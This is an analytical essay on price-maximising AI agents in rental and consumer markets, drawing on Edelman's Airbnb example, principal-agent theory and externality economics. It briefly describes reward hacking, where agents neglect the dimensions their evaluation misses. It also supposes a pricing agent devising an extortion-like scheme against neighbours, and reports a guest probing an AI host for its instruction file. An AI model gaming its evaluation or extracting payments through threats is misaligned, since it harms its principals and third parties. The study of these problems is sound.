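# Price-maximising agents in markets and their effects on communities

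## The rental agent example and the claim it illustrates

People and firms are handing more of their buying, selling and letting to software. A delegated agent is software that searches, negotiates or trades for a person or firm, called its principal. The simplest instruction a principal can give is to get the best price, and an agent with only that goal is a price-maximising agent. The worry is that these agents leave out things a person might have weighed in the same deal, such as who the tenant is or what happens to the street, and that enough such deals can damage a community.

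Joe Edelman, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which researches how to fit AI, markets and democracies to what people value, illustrated the worry with a rental example. He gave it on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, in *EP 325 Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, released on 7 October 2025. The show's *Transcript of EP 325* is rough and neither speaker has revised it, so it is reliable for the sense of the exchange but not for its wording.

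Edelman gave the example of someone who lets a property on Airbnb, a platform for short-term rentals. By default, the owner might have an agent that simply finds the highest price. That could contribute to gentrification or bring in somebody the owner would not want in the neighbourhood, such as a Russian oligarch. Jim Rutt, the host of the discussion, thought fraternity boys and bachelorette parties were a more common problem. Edelman wanted an agent that represents the owner's values instead. Without one, he feared a ruthless bidding war won by whoever could spend the most, and a slow decay of local culture as oligarchs and party groups took all the units.

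Rutt agreed that one can strip a market of all context, so that only money counts, and he said that some owners already behave that way. But he rents holiday homes himself, mostly through Airbnb's rival VRBO, and his impression was that most owners there weigh two, three or four factors. Some exchange messages with applicants to find out who they are. Rutt helps by mentioning that he is an older man who has been married for about forty years. He infers from their responses that they would rather not have young people, single people or dogs.

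This is only one customer's impression, but it matters to the argument because software that took the highest bid would lose no context if owners already did the same. "Context" here means whatever a price leaves out of an exchange: who is trading, why, and who else is affected. Rutt's remark shows that not all of it is benign. He thought that owners probably could not legally write their preferences about guests into an algorithm, and that this is why they screen people by email. Software that took the highest bid would at least ignore an applicant's age.

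### Three claims in one example

Edelman's story runs together three claims that can be true or false independently:

1. The agent drops considerations that its owner holds.
2. The deal harms people outside it.
3. Many such deals add up to a worse community.

Later sections test them separately.

In a second example from the same conversation, Edelman imagined owning an event space outside Berlin, with more applicants than free weekends, and caring a good deal about regenerative farming. One applicant is a group with a long, checkable record of running workshops on permaculture, a way of farming modelled on natural ecosystems. He picks them, perhaps at a discount, and feels that he has won. His reason is a non-monetary consideration, which is a reason other than money for preferring one deal to another. An agent told only to maximise revenue would have booked somebody else, and this would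 have failed the owner even if no neighbour was worse off. The claim holds only if the owner has such a consideration, is willing to give up money for it, and has not passed it on to the agent.

Harm to outsiders is a separate problem. An externality is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on someone who is not party to it. Rutt gave the example of ten fraternity boys who take a house for the weekend. Their cars fill the street, they sing drunkenly at three in the morning, and they may leave broken bottles in the road. The guests want the best house at the best price, and the neighbours have no part in the transaction. Rutt's landlord does care about the street. If the landlord did not, the agent would be doing exactly what its principal wants and the neighbours would still be harmed, so making the agent more faithful would not help them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues,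 2025), the paper that the podcast was about, makes the general point that a system perfectly aligned with the organisation that runs it can still produce bad outcomes if that organisation's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions.

The claim about communities is the most ambitious of the three, and it depends on two terms that people often confuse. Gentrification is the arrival of richer residents or higher-value land uses in a poorer area, with rising rents and changing shops and services. Displacement is residents leaving a home or area because they can no longer afford it or because someone forces them out. Either can happen without the other, as when a street grows richer while its existing tenants stay, or a landlord pushes out a tenant in a district that is not gentrifying. Part of the damage would come through rents alone, and economists treat effects that work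 only through prices differently from direct harms such as noise and broken glass.

Renting one home to an absent oligarch barely changes a street, so the claim has to be about many such lets. It also has to compare what owners do with the software to what the same owners would have done without it. If they would have taken the top bid themselves, the agents add speed and perhaps reach, but they are not the source of the problem. The podcast mentions only briefly a further difficulty, that a rich bidder turned away by one owner may rent from another. Edelman suggested that the oligarch might find some other place where his presence does good, and perhaps he would, but he might equally rent the house next door and do the same harm there.

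### What agents do in markets in late 2026

Most people encounter these agents when shopping. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set one up in the first month and a half, and that Meta describes shopping as the most common use. Users can have an agent watch a price for weeks or months and alert them only when it falls below a figure they choose. According to the web security firm DataDome, agents' traffic to retailers' sites grew 47% on Black Friday, while human shoppers' traffic grew 28%.

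Traffic does not measure purchases, though. NEPM also cited surveys in which shoppers' trust in agents falls sharply at the checkout. In September, TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* reported that people still rarely bought through agents and mostly used them to research products before deciding for themselves. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* noted that OpenAI had let shoppers pay directly inside ChatGPT but dropped this during the year in favour of apps that retailers run.

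Haggling over bills comes closer to pure price-maximising. Clubic's *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards* describes how the engineer AJ Stuyvenberg, who had a rival offer of faster internet for $50 a month, set ChatGPT to renegotiate his Verizon contract. After a little over an hour of live chat, the agent had cut the bill from $94.99 to $69.99 a month and won a $47.50 loyalty credit, saving him $347.50 over a year. Noah Shinn, who runs an agent called Instinct, told a podcast that it goes through a user's bank transactions, cancels subscriptions it finds to be forgotten, duplicated or useless, and reports only the sum saved.

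Agents now make phone calls. Bob Lindsey, a Muse user in Houston, told NPR in a story carried by NEPM that his agent had cancelled one subscription by phone and negotiated a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, can call businesses for paying subscribers and send back a summary, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*. The founder of Wajo, whose agent Fo handles refunds and negotiates healthcare costs, told CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* that such systems are still very hybrid, with human assistants on call to finish the job.

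A broadband contract has little context to lose. The effects on other people are less obvious, but the sums could be large. Clubic cited a Business Insider calculation that insurers would lose $2.8 billion a year in premiums if 5% of Americans with car and home insurance used an agent and got 10% off. It is unclear who would end up paying for that, and The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* raised the prospect of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses.

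Edelman's example concerns letting, where the software is mostly used to communicate with applicants. EliseAI (2026), a company that sells such software, published a survey of 350 decision-makers at US apartment operators, in which 58% were using AI in leasing and 34% had fully embedded AI in their daily operations. The company has a commercial interest in high adoption figures, although a third party ran the survey. In *How AI is changing the apartment search*, Swartz (2026) described chatbots that answer renters' questions about a flat, suggest others and schedule a tour. Swartz also noted that California is starting to regulate how landlords use AI in marketing apartments.

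AI also answers messages for short-term lets, often without the guest knowing. In *Your Airbnb host might actually be AI*, Jacobs described an exchange from April 2026 about a house near New York City that sleeps 19. A guest, apparently to test whether a human was replying, asked for the host's instruction file and a French toast recipe. The host account sent the recipe, then returned to a dispute over the price of a rebooking, saying the management team was still reviewing it. Airbnb allows some hosts to connect approved outside software to handle messages when they are unavailable, but still expects hosts to be reachable.

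The tools in these accounts answer enquiries, book tours and deal with complaints. Edelman's agent would also interview the applicants and choose one. That does not look technically far off in late 2026, but his example is still more a forecast about letting than a description of current practice.

Home sales are at a similar stage. Robert Levine of Miami used ChatGPT to plan the pricing, marketing and negotiation of his house sale, and a lawyer to handle the final paperwork. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Beats Agents?*, he sold the house for $954,800, roughly $100,000 above local estate agents' estimates. The Indian Express' *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot* describes a technology journalist trying much the same approach in upstate New York. Both men could still decide which buyer to accept, so a chatbot that advises a seller leaves room for scruples that a fully delegated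 sale might not.

### Where sellers keep agents out

Many sellers do not want to deal with agents at all. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, after asking Meta to remove the store from the assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon also has an obvious commercial reason. The Daily Upside put its expected advertising sales for the year at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants paying for better placement in search results, which is worth little if software does the searching. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expected retailers to divide roughly along these lines, with those that sell their shoppers' attention on one side. Neale Mahoney, a Stanford economist, told CBS News that firms block agents because agents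 make it harder for them to raise revenue.

United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase also ban agents from transacting for customers, and eBay and Kohl's restrict them to varying degrees. Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy allow them. Some of the blocking is accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* found that Walmart's checks that visitors are human were unintentionally blocking Muse, and that the property site Zillow's defences against data scraping sometimes block agents it permits.

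The courts have so far leaned towards the shopper. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser logs into customers' accounts and places orders for them, and won an injunction in March 2026. On 4 August a federal appeals court threw out the injunction, holding that the users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* called it the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. But the case continues, and Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) pointed out that retailers can still enforce their terms of service and use technical blocks.

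These barriers mainly affect agents that buy. A host using Airbnb-approved software does not face them, so they offer little protection against the scenario Edelman described.

His scenario also assumes that the agent acts in its user's interest, at least financially. Lindsay Owens, who runs the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, warned in the CBS News report that a company could steer users towards products that earn it a commission. Manchon (2026) writes in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* that a shopper who uses an agent gets a short list and never sees what the agent left out.

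### Three responses

People who take the worry seriously disagree about how to address it. Edelman and colleagues would build values into the agents using "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people care about and why. Others look to easier bargaining. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to dramatically cut transaction costs (the time, effort and money spent finding, negotiating and enforcing a deal). If they are right, neighbours with their own agents might be able to bargain over a let that now goes ahead without them. A third view is that agents should keep seeking the best price within limits set by law. For example, the US Justice Department's proposed settlement of November 2025 with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software for landlords, would bar the company from feeding competitors' current private data into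 its models.

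## Delegation theory and the agent told to maximise price

Suppose an owner has a flat to let. A business that rents homes to visitors bids €1,800 a month, and a local family bids €1,500. The owner would give up €350 a month to keep the flat for residents. If the visitors come, lost sleep and general nuisance will cost twenty neighbouring households €20 a month each, or €400 in total.

An agent told to get the best price picks the visitor business, which offers €1,800 a month in rent against the family's €1,500. But the owner values having residents at €350 a month, so the agent's choice leaves her €50 a month worse off.

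Now suppose she would give up only €200. The family's offer is then worth €1,700 to her, and even an agent that followed her wishes perfectly would pick the visitors. The neighbours lose the same €400, although nobody has misunderstood the owner. (Whether their loss makes the let inefficient is a matter for the theory of externalities.)

| Per month | Visitor business | Local family |
|---|---|---|
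| Rent | €1,800 | €1,500 |
| Worth to an owner who would give up €350 for residents | €1,800 | €1,850 |
| Worth to an owner who would give up €200 for residents | €1,800 | €1,700 |
| Neighbours' loss | €400 | €0 |

A price-only instruction leaves the owner worse off only when her regard for residents is larger than the gap between the bids, and her loss is the difference. If her regard is worth €350, she loses €50 when the gap is €300, €250 when the gap is €100, and nothing when the visitors bid €1,900. So the agent serves her worst when the bids are close, which is also when a small discount would have got her what she wanted.

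### Why effort goes to what gets measured

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that so many jobs pay a fixed wage, even where the employer has good measures of output, because most jobs have several parts and only some are easy to measure. Pay tied to the measurable part makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from the rest. Teachers on test-score bonuses may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers on piece rates may let quality slip or mistreat the machines.

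They prove a strong version of this for a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The contractor divides his time between things she cannot measure, such as courtesy and attention to detail, and things she can, such as finishing on time. In the model, the job is worth nothing to her without some of the unmeasured work. The contractor finds every hour equally burdensome, however he spends it, and is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. If she offers a bonus for finishing on time, any hour he spends on unmeasured work could have earned him money, so he does none and the job is worthless to her. On a fixed fee, he does not mind how he splits his time, so he splits it as she asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

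In letting, rent is the part of the job that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that a theory about pay can apply even to software, which draws no wage and does not tire, with the objective that designers give the machine taking the place of the contract. Designers tend to think of a task as one thing when it is several. Fetching coffee, for example, also involves not hurting anyone in the break room.

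They also point out that a human agent brings common sense about what other people expect, which a pure maximiser lacks. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person on the same terms walks round the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. A human letting agent on commission would likewise guess that an owner who lives upstairs does not want a stag-party business below. Today's language models have picked up a good deal of this common sense from human writing, so a chatbot told to get the best price may not act like a pure maximiser, though how close it comes is an empirical question.

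Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the multitask argument into a theorem about AI agents. Their agent spreads limited effort over several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent responds to the evaluation rather than to what the principal wants. The agent gives a dimension that the evaluation misses only 1 − λ of the weight the principal would give it, and gives every covered dimension a larger share of the principal's weight than that. As a result, the agent puts too little effort into the missed dimensions, however the developers trained it. The theorem covers only values of λ below 1. At λ = 1, the limit that describes a pure price-maximising agent, missed dimensions would get no weight.

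Wang and Huang also expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools. Tools interact in pairs, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation budgets seldom grow that fast. These results are mathematical, and Wang and Huang list experiments as future work. They also note that effort towards one goal can serve another. An agent that has the flat cleaned to attract higher bids also gives the owner a clean flat, even if she didn't ask for one.

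The owner could tell the agent to let only to residents, since Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that constraints can substitute for incentives. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes designers doing much the same when they add an ethical standard as a constraint on what a system may choose. With the bids above, the rule works and the family gets the flat. But if the visitors had offered €2,000, the owner would have preferred that to the family's offer, which is worth €1,850 to her, and the rule would have cost her €150.

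A better instruction would be to add €350 to any resident's bid and then take the highest, which gives the right result in both cases. But owners can't always write down such figures, because people care about more things than they can list. If they could, the first claim, that agents drop considerations their owners hold, would mostly fail.

### When the instruction leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can tell a machine about only some of what she values. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, and her utility rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so she cannot keep increasing one without eventually giving up some of another. She gives the machine an objective that includes J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the machine keeps increasing the value of that objective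 for as long as it can.

If this process settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a named attribute, and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

That might be tolerable if the floors are not too bad. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not:

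- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level of utility is compact.) Diminishing returns are the usual reason: each further unit of an attribute adds less to her utility, or uses up more of the shared resource.
- At least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

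Under these conditions, pursuing any incomplete objective, however carefully she chose it, eventually pushes her utility below any given level, including the level she started from. Conversely, if the first condition fails, a machine can push at least one incomplete objective to its limit while her utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best they can do is 5 on each, a total of 20. If they include only revenue and engagement in its objective, and the floor for the other two is zero, the system scores about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation,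 total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, so the early results would have pleased an owner who judged the system by them.

A single let carries much less risk, because the agent chooses only once between two bids and can cost the owner at most €50. The theorem matters more when an agent can adjust many things and has time to keep adjusting them. Suppose it can also set the number of beds, the quiet hours, the minimum stay and the cleaning budget. Each has some setting that brings in more money, and if the owner mentioned only money, the agent will move them all towards those settings.

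Legal limits on noise or overcrowding act as floors in this model. If the floors are high enough, disaster is no longer guaranteed, although the agent will still push everything it was not told about down to the legal minimum. The model also includes only the owner's utility, so the neighbours' sleep matters only as much as the owner cares about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the problem of combining several people's preferences for later work.

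Money is also an awkward objective because people mostly want it for the sake of something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the real goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long period in an ordinary state. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for waiting at an intermediate step, a machine that maximises its average reward will stay at that step for good. The example depends on the period being very long, so it is better evidence that a small error in the objective can have severe effects than that it usually does.

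Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the machine changing anything the person has not mentioned, so that any gain on the named attributes is a real gain. This rule favours the family if residents have always lived in the flat, but visitors if it is already full of them. It is also hard to implement, because the machine has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

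The other remedy is to keep revising the instruction. The person watches what happens and, at regular intervals, either names the attributes she would now gain most from improving or switches the machine off. This guarantees improvement only if the machine never sacrifices an unnamed attribute unnecessarily and works slowly compared with how often she checks. If she cannot assume the first condition, her only safe course is to switch it off immediately. In theory, using both remedies together leads to the best possible state, but an owner who first hears about a let after the tenants have signed a year's lease is not making the regular revisions this remedy requires.

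### How much the owner can lose

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, derived a limit on the damage to the principal. Call the principal's welfare W and the delegate's objective U, and let D be the difference between them, U − W, for each available option. The delegate picks the option with the highest U, so its choice scores at least as high on U as the principal's favourite does. Rearranging that inequality gives:

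principal's loss ≤ D(delegate's choice) − D(principal's favourite) ≤ 2 × the largest absolute value of D

For the flat, U is the rent. With €350 of regard for residents, D is zero for the visitors and −€350 for the family, so the tighter limit is €350 and the looser one is €700. The true loss is €50. The tighter limit is €300 too high because it leaves out the agent's gain on its own measure, which here is the extra rent. The limit is useful for showing that a delegate whose goal is nearly right cannot do its principal much harm, but we can learn little from it about a delegate that ignores something its principal cares about a lot.

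The limit also requires U and W to be on a common scale, so the owner must be able to express her regard for residents in euros. If there is something she would not give up for any sum, D has no largest value and her loss has no finite limit.

Perrier's wider subject is the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets, under strict conditions, leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. A delegate with the wrong goal breaks one of those conditions. The outcome might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer proves it, even if every market clears. Perrier suggests liability, audits and disclosure of what the agent's objective rewards. All three would help the owner who loses €50, but none is aimed at the neighbours, whose €400 is left out of D unless the owner counts it in her own welfare.

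### Taking the money and doing good with it

There is a serious argument that the owner's concern for residents should not be passed on to the agent, although the discussion so far has treated its absence as a failing. On this view, the software should get €1,800, and the owner, now €300 a month better off, should do good with the money herself.

This has attractions. The family that happened to bid may not be the one that most needs help, and €300 a month towards somebody else's rent might do more good than a discount for that family. Rent is an easy goal to state and check, so the owner will notice if the agent does badly. An agent free to judge who deserves the flat could pass off poor results, or prejudice, as judgement. The owner would also not have to trust software with a moral decision.

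Milton Friedman made the best-known version of this argument, about companies, in 1970. He argued that managers should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom, and leave good works to individuals and government. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept this reasoning when it comes to charitable donations, because shareholders can achieve just as much by giving away a dollar themselves as the company can by giving it away for them. They also accept that managers can use ethical goals as cover for serving themselves.

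But Hart and Zingales think Friedman's division of labour fails when the same act makes the money and does the harm, and nobody can cheaply reverse the harm. Shareholders would need a project that undoes the harm, and often there is none. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who worry about shootings may achieve less by spending the profits on gun control than if Walmart didn't sell the magazines.

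The flat fails the same test, because the visitors bring in €300 of extra rent and do €400 of harm. Even if the owner passes on all the extra rent, each household receives €15 for a loss of €20, and the street is still €100 short. But undoing the harm can cost less than the harm itself. If €250 a month of soundproofing and supervision would remove the whole nuisance, she should take the visitors, pay for the work and keep the remaining €50. This assumes that she minded only the nuisance, since soundproofing would not bring families back to the staircase if she wanted them there.

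Hart and Zingales express the choice as a formula. The owner gives harm to others a weight λ (unrelated to the λ above), from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she counts it in full. She turns down the more profitable and more harmful option when λ is greater than the extra profit divided by the harm, which here is 300/400, or 0.75. If her regard for residents is really concern about the neighbours' losses, then €350 of regard is a weight of 350/400, or 0.875, and she picks the family. With €200 of regard, her weight is 0.5, and she picks the visitors.

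Hart and Zingales concede that where shareholders disagree enough about ethics, profit may be the best aim they can agree on. A flat with one owner does not have this problem. Nobody would deny, they point out, that a company's sole shareholder can tell its directors to pursue what she wants, whether or not it makes the most money. Friedman would also be right if laws made every business bear the full cost of the harm it does, but Hart and Zingales doubt that governments manage this.

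### Amoral drift and the market for property

Hart and Zingales also argue that companies whose shares trade freely tend to drift towards ignoring the harm they do, even when most of their shareholders would prefer otherwise, which they call "amoral drift". In one of their examples, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while doing $60 of damage through pollution. Suppose most of its shareholders would vote for the clean option. A bidder who cares only about money offers, say, $120 for the company and announces that anyone who holds out will get less. Each shareholder owns so little that her decision will almost certainly not affect the result, so she does not feel responsible for it and takes the better price. The bid succeeds and the company starts to pollute.

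In the model, nobody does the reverse and buys a polluting company to clean it up, because the buyer would have to pay $150 for a company that would then earn $100. People take harm into account when they feel responsible for causing it, but they get no lasting satisfaction (economists call it a "warm glow") from having prevented it, so nothing makes up for the $50 loss.

They acknowledge that the drift is weaker than it used to be, because US law and company defences now make such takeovers difficult. The drift also depends on how people think about morality. If shareholders acted only on rules they would want everyone to follow, many would refuse the bid. A shareholder who felt guilty about harm she had failed to prevent might sometimes buy a polluting company to clean it up.

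Hart and Zingales do not discuss property, but their argument can be extended to suggest that owners with price-only agents would outbid everyone else for it in the same way. Ignore running costs and suppose that buyers want a 5% annual return. A flat let at the highest rent, €1,800 a month, is then worth €432,000, while the same flat let to a family at €1,500 is worth €360,000. A buyer whose agent will take the highest rent can therefore outbid a buyer who means to let to families by up to €72,000. After the sale, no one who means to let to families will pay enough to buy the flat back.

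This depends almost entirely on the assumption that there is no warm glow. If the owner enjoys having residents in the building and values this at €350 a month, the flat is worth €1,850 a month to her, or €444,000, and she would outbid the price-only buyer. So would anyone who values residents enough to choose the family in the first place. The owner may still struggle to borrow the money, because she can show a bank only €1,500 a month in rent.

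The seller of a flat also differs from a shareholder in the takeover because she decides the outcome alone, whereas the takeover works because no single shareholder does. If she feels responsible for what the buyer will do with the flat, she can refuse the higher bid. A price-maximising agent acting for her could remove this check by selling to the top bidder without asking who it is. It might also make her feel less responsible for the sale, an effect that experiments on delegation have tested.

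Competition may slow the drift. Hart and Zingales show that when rivals' cheaper and dirtier production pushes prices down far enough, a company gives up less profit by staying clean. Similarly, if so many owners let to visitors that the visitor business bids only €1,650, the extra rent is €150, and even the owner with €200 of regard prefers to let to the family. Hart and Zingales stress that their analysis is simple and leaves out the possibility that people who become poorer care less about ethics.

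Hart and Zingales also consider a company that stays clean and loses its customers to a dirty rival. The owner faces the same problem if the oligarch rents next door instead, because the owner has then given up €300 a month and the neighbours still lose their €400. They ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, and leave the question open.

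## Externality theory and the highest bid

An agent can serve its owner perfectly and still choose a tenant who creates less total value than another bidder would, counting everyone affected. Suppose each bidder has offered the full amount the flat is worth to them. The rent doesn't change the total, because the owner receives what the tenant pays. The visitor business gets €1,800 a month of value from the flat and the neighbours lose €400, so the total is €1,400. The family gets €1,500 and nobody loses anything, so letting to the business, the highest bidder, creates €100 a month less value than letting to the family.

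The sum leaves out the owner's regard for residents. Including it would widen the gap if she simply likes having them in the building, but would count the same harm twice if she likes having them because the neighbours then sleep better.

Economists call an outcome efficient if it has the largest total, even if it includes considerable nuisance. Choosing the visitors is inefficient here only because the €400 of harm exceeds the €300 gap between the bids. If each of the twenty households lost €12 a month instead of €20, the harm would be €240 and the visitors would be the efficient choice. The break-even point is €15 per household.

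### Auctions in which outsiders care who wins

An ordinary auction doesn't account for the harm to neighbours because they don't want the flat. Each household would pay up to €20 a month to keep the visitors out, but it could do that in the auction only by outbidding them, and it wouldn't pay €1,800 to avoid a harm it values at €20.

*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes two established firms that can each afford to buy a licence just to keep out a possible newcomer. Either firm would gain by doing so, but each would rather the other paid, so at least one of them will sometimes stay away from the auction. With three or more bidders who care who wins, standard auctions usually fail to produce the largest total value for the bidders.

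Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out what a seller should do instead to make the most money. Their opening example is Ukraine, which inherited a large nuclear arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons but feared who else might get them, so Ukraine could earn money from countries that bought nothing. It agreed to give the weapons up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million towards dismantling them and another $350 million in economic aid.

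In their mechanism, the seller invites everyone whom the sale affects, including people who don't want the object. She announces that if any one of them refuses to take part, she will sell to the buyer whom that person most fears. Each participant will then pay up to the amount of harm they avoid. For the flat, this works out as follows:

- The family wins and pays €1,500.
- Each neighbouring household pays €20 because the visitors did not get the flat, which comes to €400.
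- The owner collects €1,900.

So an owner who cares only about money picks the right tenant and earns €100 more than the visitors offered. In this example, the ordinary auction fails because it takes offers from too few people, not because the owner maximises revenue.

But each household has paid €20 to avoid losing €20, so it is as badly off as if the visitors had come, and the owner has kept the difference. Many people would call this extortion. An agent that could message the whole street might come up with a similar scheme, and an instruction to get the best price would not rule it out.

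The threat also has to be believable. If one household refuses to pay and the owner carries on with the other nineteen, she still collects €1,880, which is more than the visitors' €1,800. She would lose money by carrying out the threat, and a household that works this out can keep its €20. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit in advance.

They also show that the efficient result depends on what people know. A stag-party organiser has a better idea than the owner of how loud the weekend will be, and his bid does not reveal it. If the owner knows only the average harm that such guests cause, she will sometimes accept a group she should have refused. She will also sometimes refuse a worthwhile sale because she is trying to get more money out of bidders whose limits she doesn't know.

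Jehiel and Moldovanu show that if people's private knowledge concerns only their own gains and losses, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms still produce the largest total value when outsiders care who wins. Everyone reports what each outcome is worth to them, and the outcome with the highest total goes ahead. In the usual version, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their taking part causes everyone else. Without the family, the flat would go to the visitors for a total of €1,400, so the family pays €1,400. No single neighbouring household changes the result, so the neighbours pay nothing.

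That is a much better deal for the street, but the owner gets €400 less than the visitors had offered. A price-maximising agent would not choose this method unless someone required it to.

Choosing the right tenant may not be enough either, because the family could sublet to the visitors for €1,800 and keep €300 a month. In one model that Jehiel and Moldovanu describe, owners can keep reselling an object until a fixed deadline, and the first owner doesn't affect who ends up with it. The final owner may not be the best one for everyone unless each person affected can veto a sale. They suggest allocating the object well at the start and then restricting resale, which for the flat would mean banning subletting.

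### Noise and higher rents

The visitors' noise is a direct externality, because it makes the neighbours worse off without changing any price. NYU Stern's *The Costs of Home-Sharing Platforms* lists noise, ignored building rules, crowded shared facilities and uncertainty among the harms that short-term lets can cause neighbouring tenants.

The extent of this kind of harm depends heavily on who makes the decision. Filippas and Horton (2018), in *The Tragedy of Your Upstairs Neighbors*, model a city in which people can let their homes to visitors. There is too much home-sharing when individuals decide for themselves, whereas building owners who set the policy for their buildings take the harm into account. In the example of the flat, if the owner also owned the twenty neighbouring homes, the nuisance could cut the rent that those tenants were willing to pay by up to €400 a month, and she would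 turn the visitors away for purely financial reasons.

A pecuniary externality, by contrast, transfers money from one group to another through prices. If so many owners switch to letting to visitors that 100 nearby tenants each pay €50 a month more in rent, the tenants lose €5,000 a month and their landlords gain the same amount. The total is unchanged, but the tenants are worse off.

Some tenants will move rather than pay. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why economists usually ignore this effect when price changes are small. If a tenant leaves over an extra €5 a month, then at the old rent she preferred her home to her next best option by at most €5 a month, so she loses no more than that by moving.

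A tenant can lose a lot from a large rent increase. Suppose she pays €1,000 and would pay at most €1,200 to stay. A newcomer offers €1,300, and she has to leave. She loses €200, the landlord gains €300, and the newcomer gets a flat worth at least what he pays for it. Together, the three are at least €100 better off. The landlord could give her €200 and still gain €100, but nothing obliges him to.

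Effects that work only through prices do not make a competitive market inefficient, provided that nobody can move prices alone and there is a market for everything people care about, including insurance against every risk. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, credit this general result to the economist Tibor Scitovsky (1954).

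In practice, the two kinds of effect can be hard to separate. In the model in *In Search of Peace and Quiet*, the option of letting to visitors makes a home more valuable to own, but visitors next door can make it less pleasant to live in. If the nuisance is great enough, house prices fall. Because that fall reflects the nuisance, counting both in full would overstate the damage.

### Replies on behalf of the tenants

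The standard result assumes that people can insure against anything, but tenants can't buy insurance against their neighbourhood becoming fashionable. Lee and Zeckhauser show with a numerical example why missing insurance matters. Two groups of people each produce a different good. Everyone chooses how much to produce for each of two equally likely futures before knowing which will happen, and they trade afterwards. Left to themselves, they each get an expected utility of 1.2091. If everyone had taken slightly more risk, they would each have got 1.2106. No individual can bring this about, because one person's output hardly affects the price.

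The gain is tiny, and in a second example people do better by taking less risk. So the examples prove that price effects can make a market inefficient, but we can't tell from them how much this matters for rents.

Greenwald and Stiglitz show more generally that when insurance markets are incomplete, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off, because traders ignore their own small effect on the risks that other people face. An owner who switches from tenants to visitors may make the next jump in rents slightly sharper, and tenants whose wages do not rise with rents bear that risk. The inefficiency disappears if everyone is identical or nobody minds risk, but neither is true of a city. This does not show that a tax on short-term lets would be the right one. Greenwald and Stiglitz also leave out the politics of introducing such taxes, and acknowledge that critics may therefore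 doubt whether the improvement is possible.

Their proof also assumes that all profits go to people within the economy. If the landlords live abroad, the €5,000 cancels out only if we count them as well as the tenants. A city government might reasonably count only the tenants. In Filippas and Horton's model, though, a city that considers only its residents allows too little home-sharing.

Unequal wealth is a simpler objection, and probably the one most people have in mind. A bid depends on how much somebody wants the flat and on how much money they have. If the visitors are silent and so do not harm the neighbours, their €1,800 bid makes them the efficient choice. But if the family were richer, it might bid €2,000, and the efficient choice would change even though nobody wanted the flat any more or less. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues more broadly that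 prices reflect scarcity, property rights and market power, and do not reveal the total value of the society that results.

The usual advice to governments is to deal with inequality through taxes and benefits and leave rents alone, but this works less well in a city where residents never receive the benefits. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that if the government cannot offset the effects on distribution, the best tax has to give different weights to different people's gains and losses.

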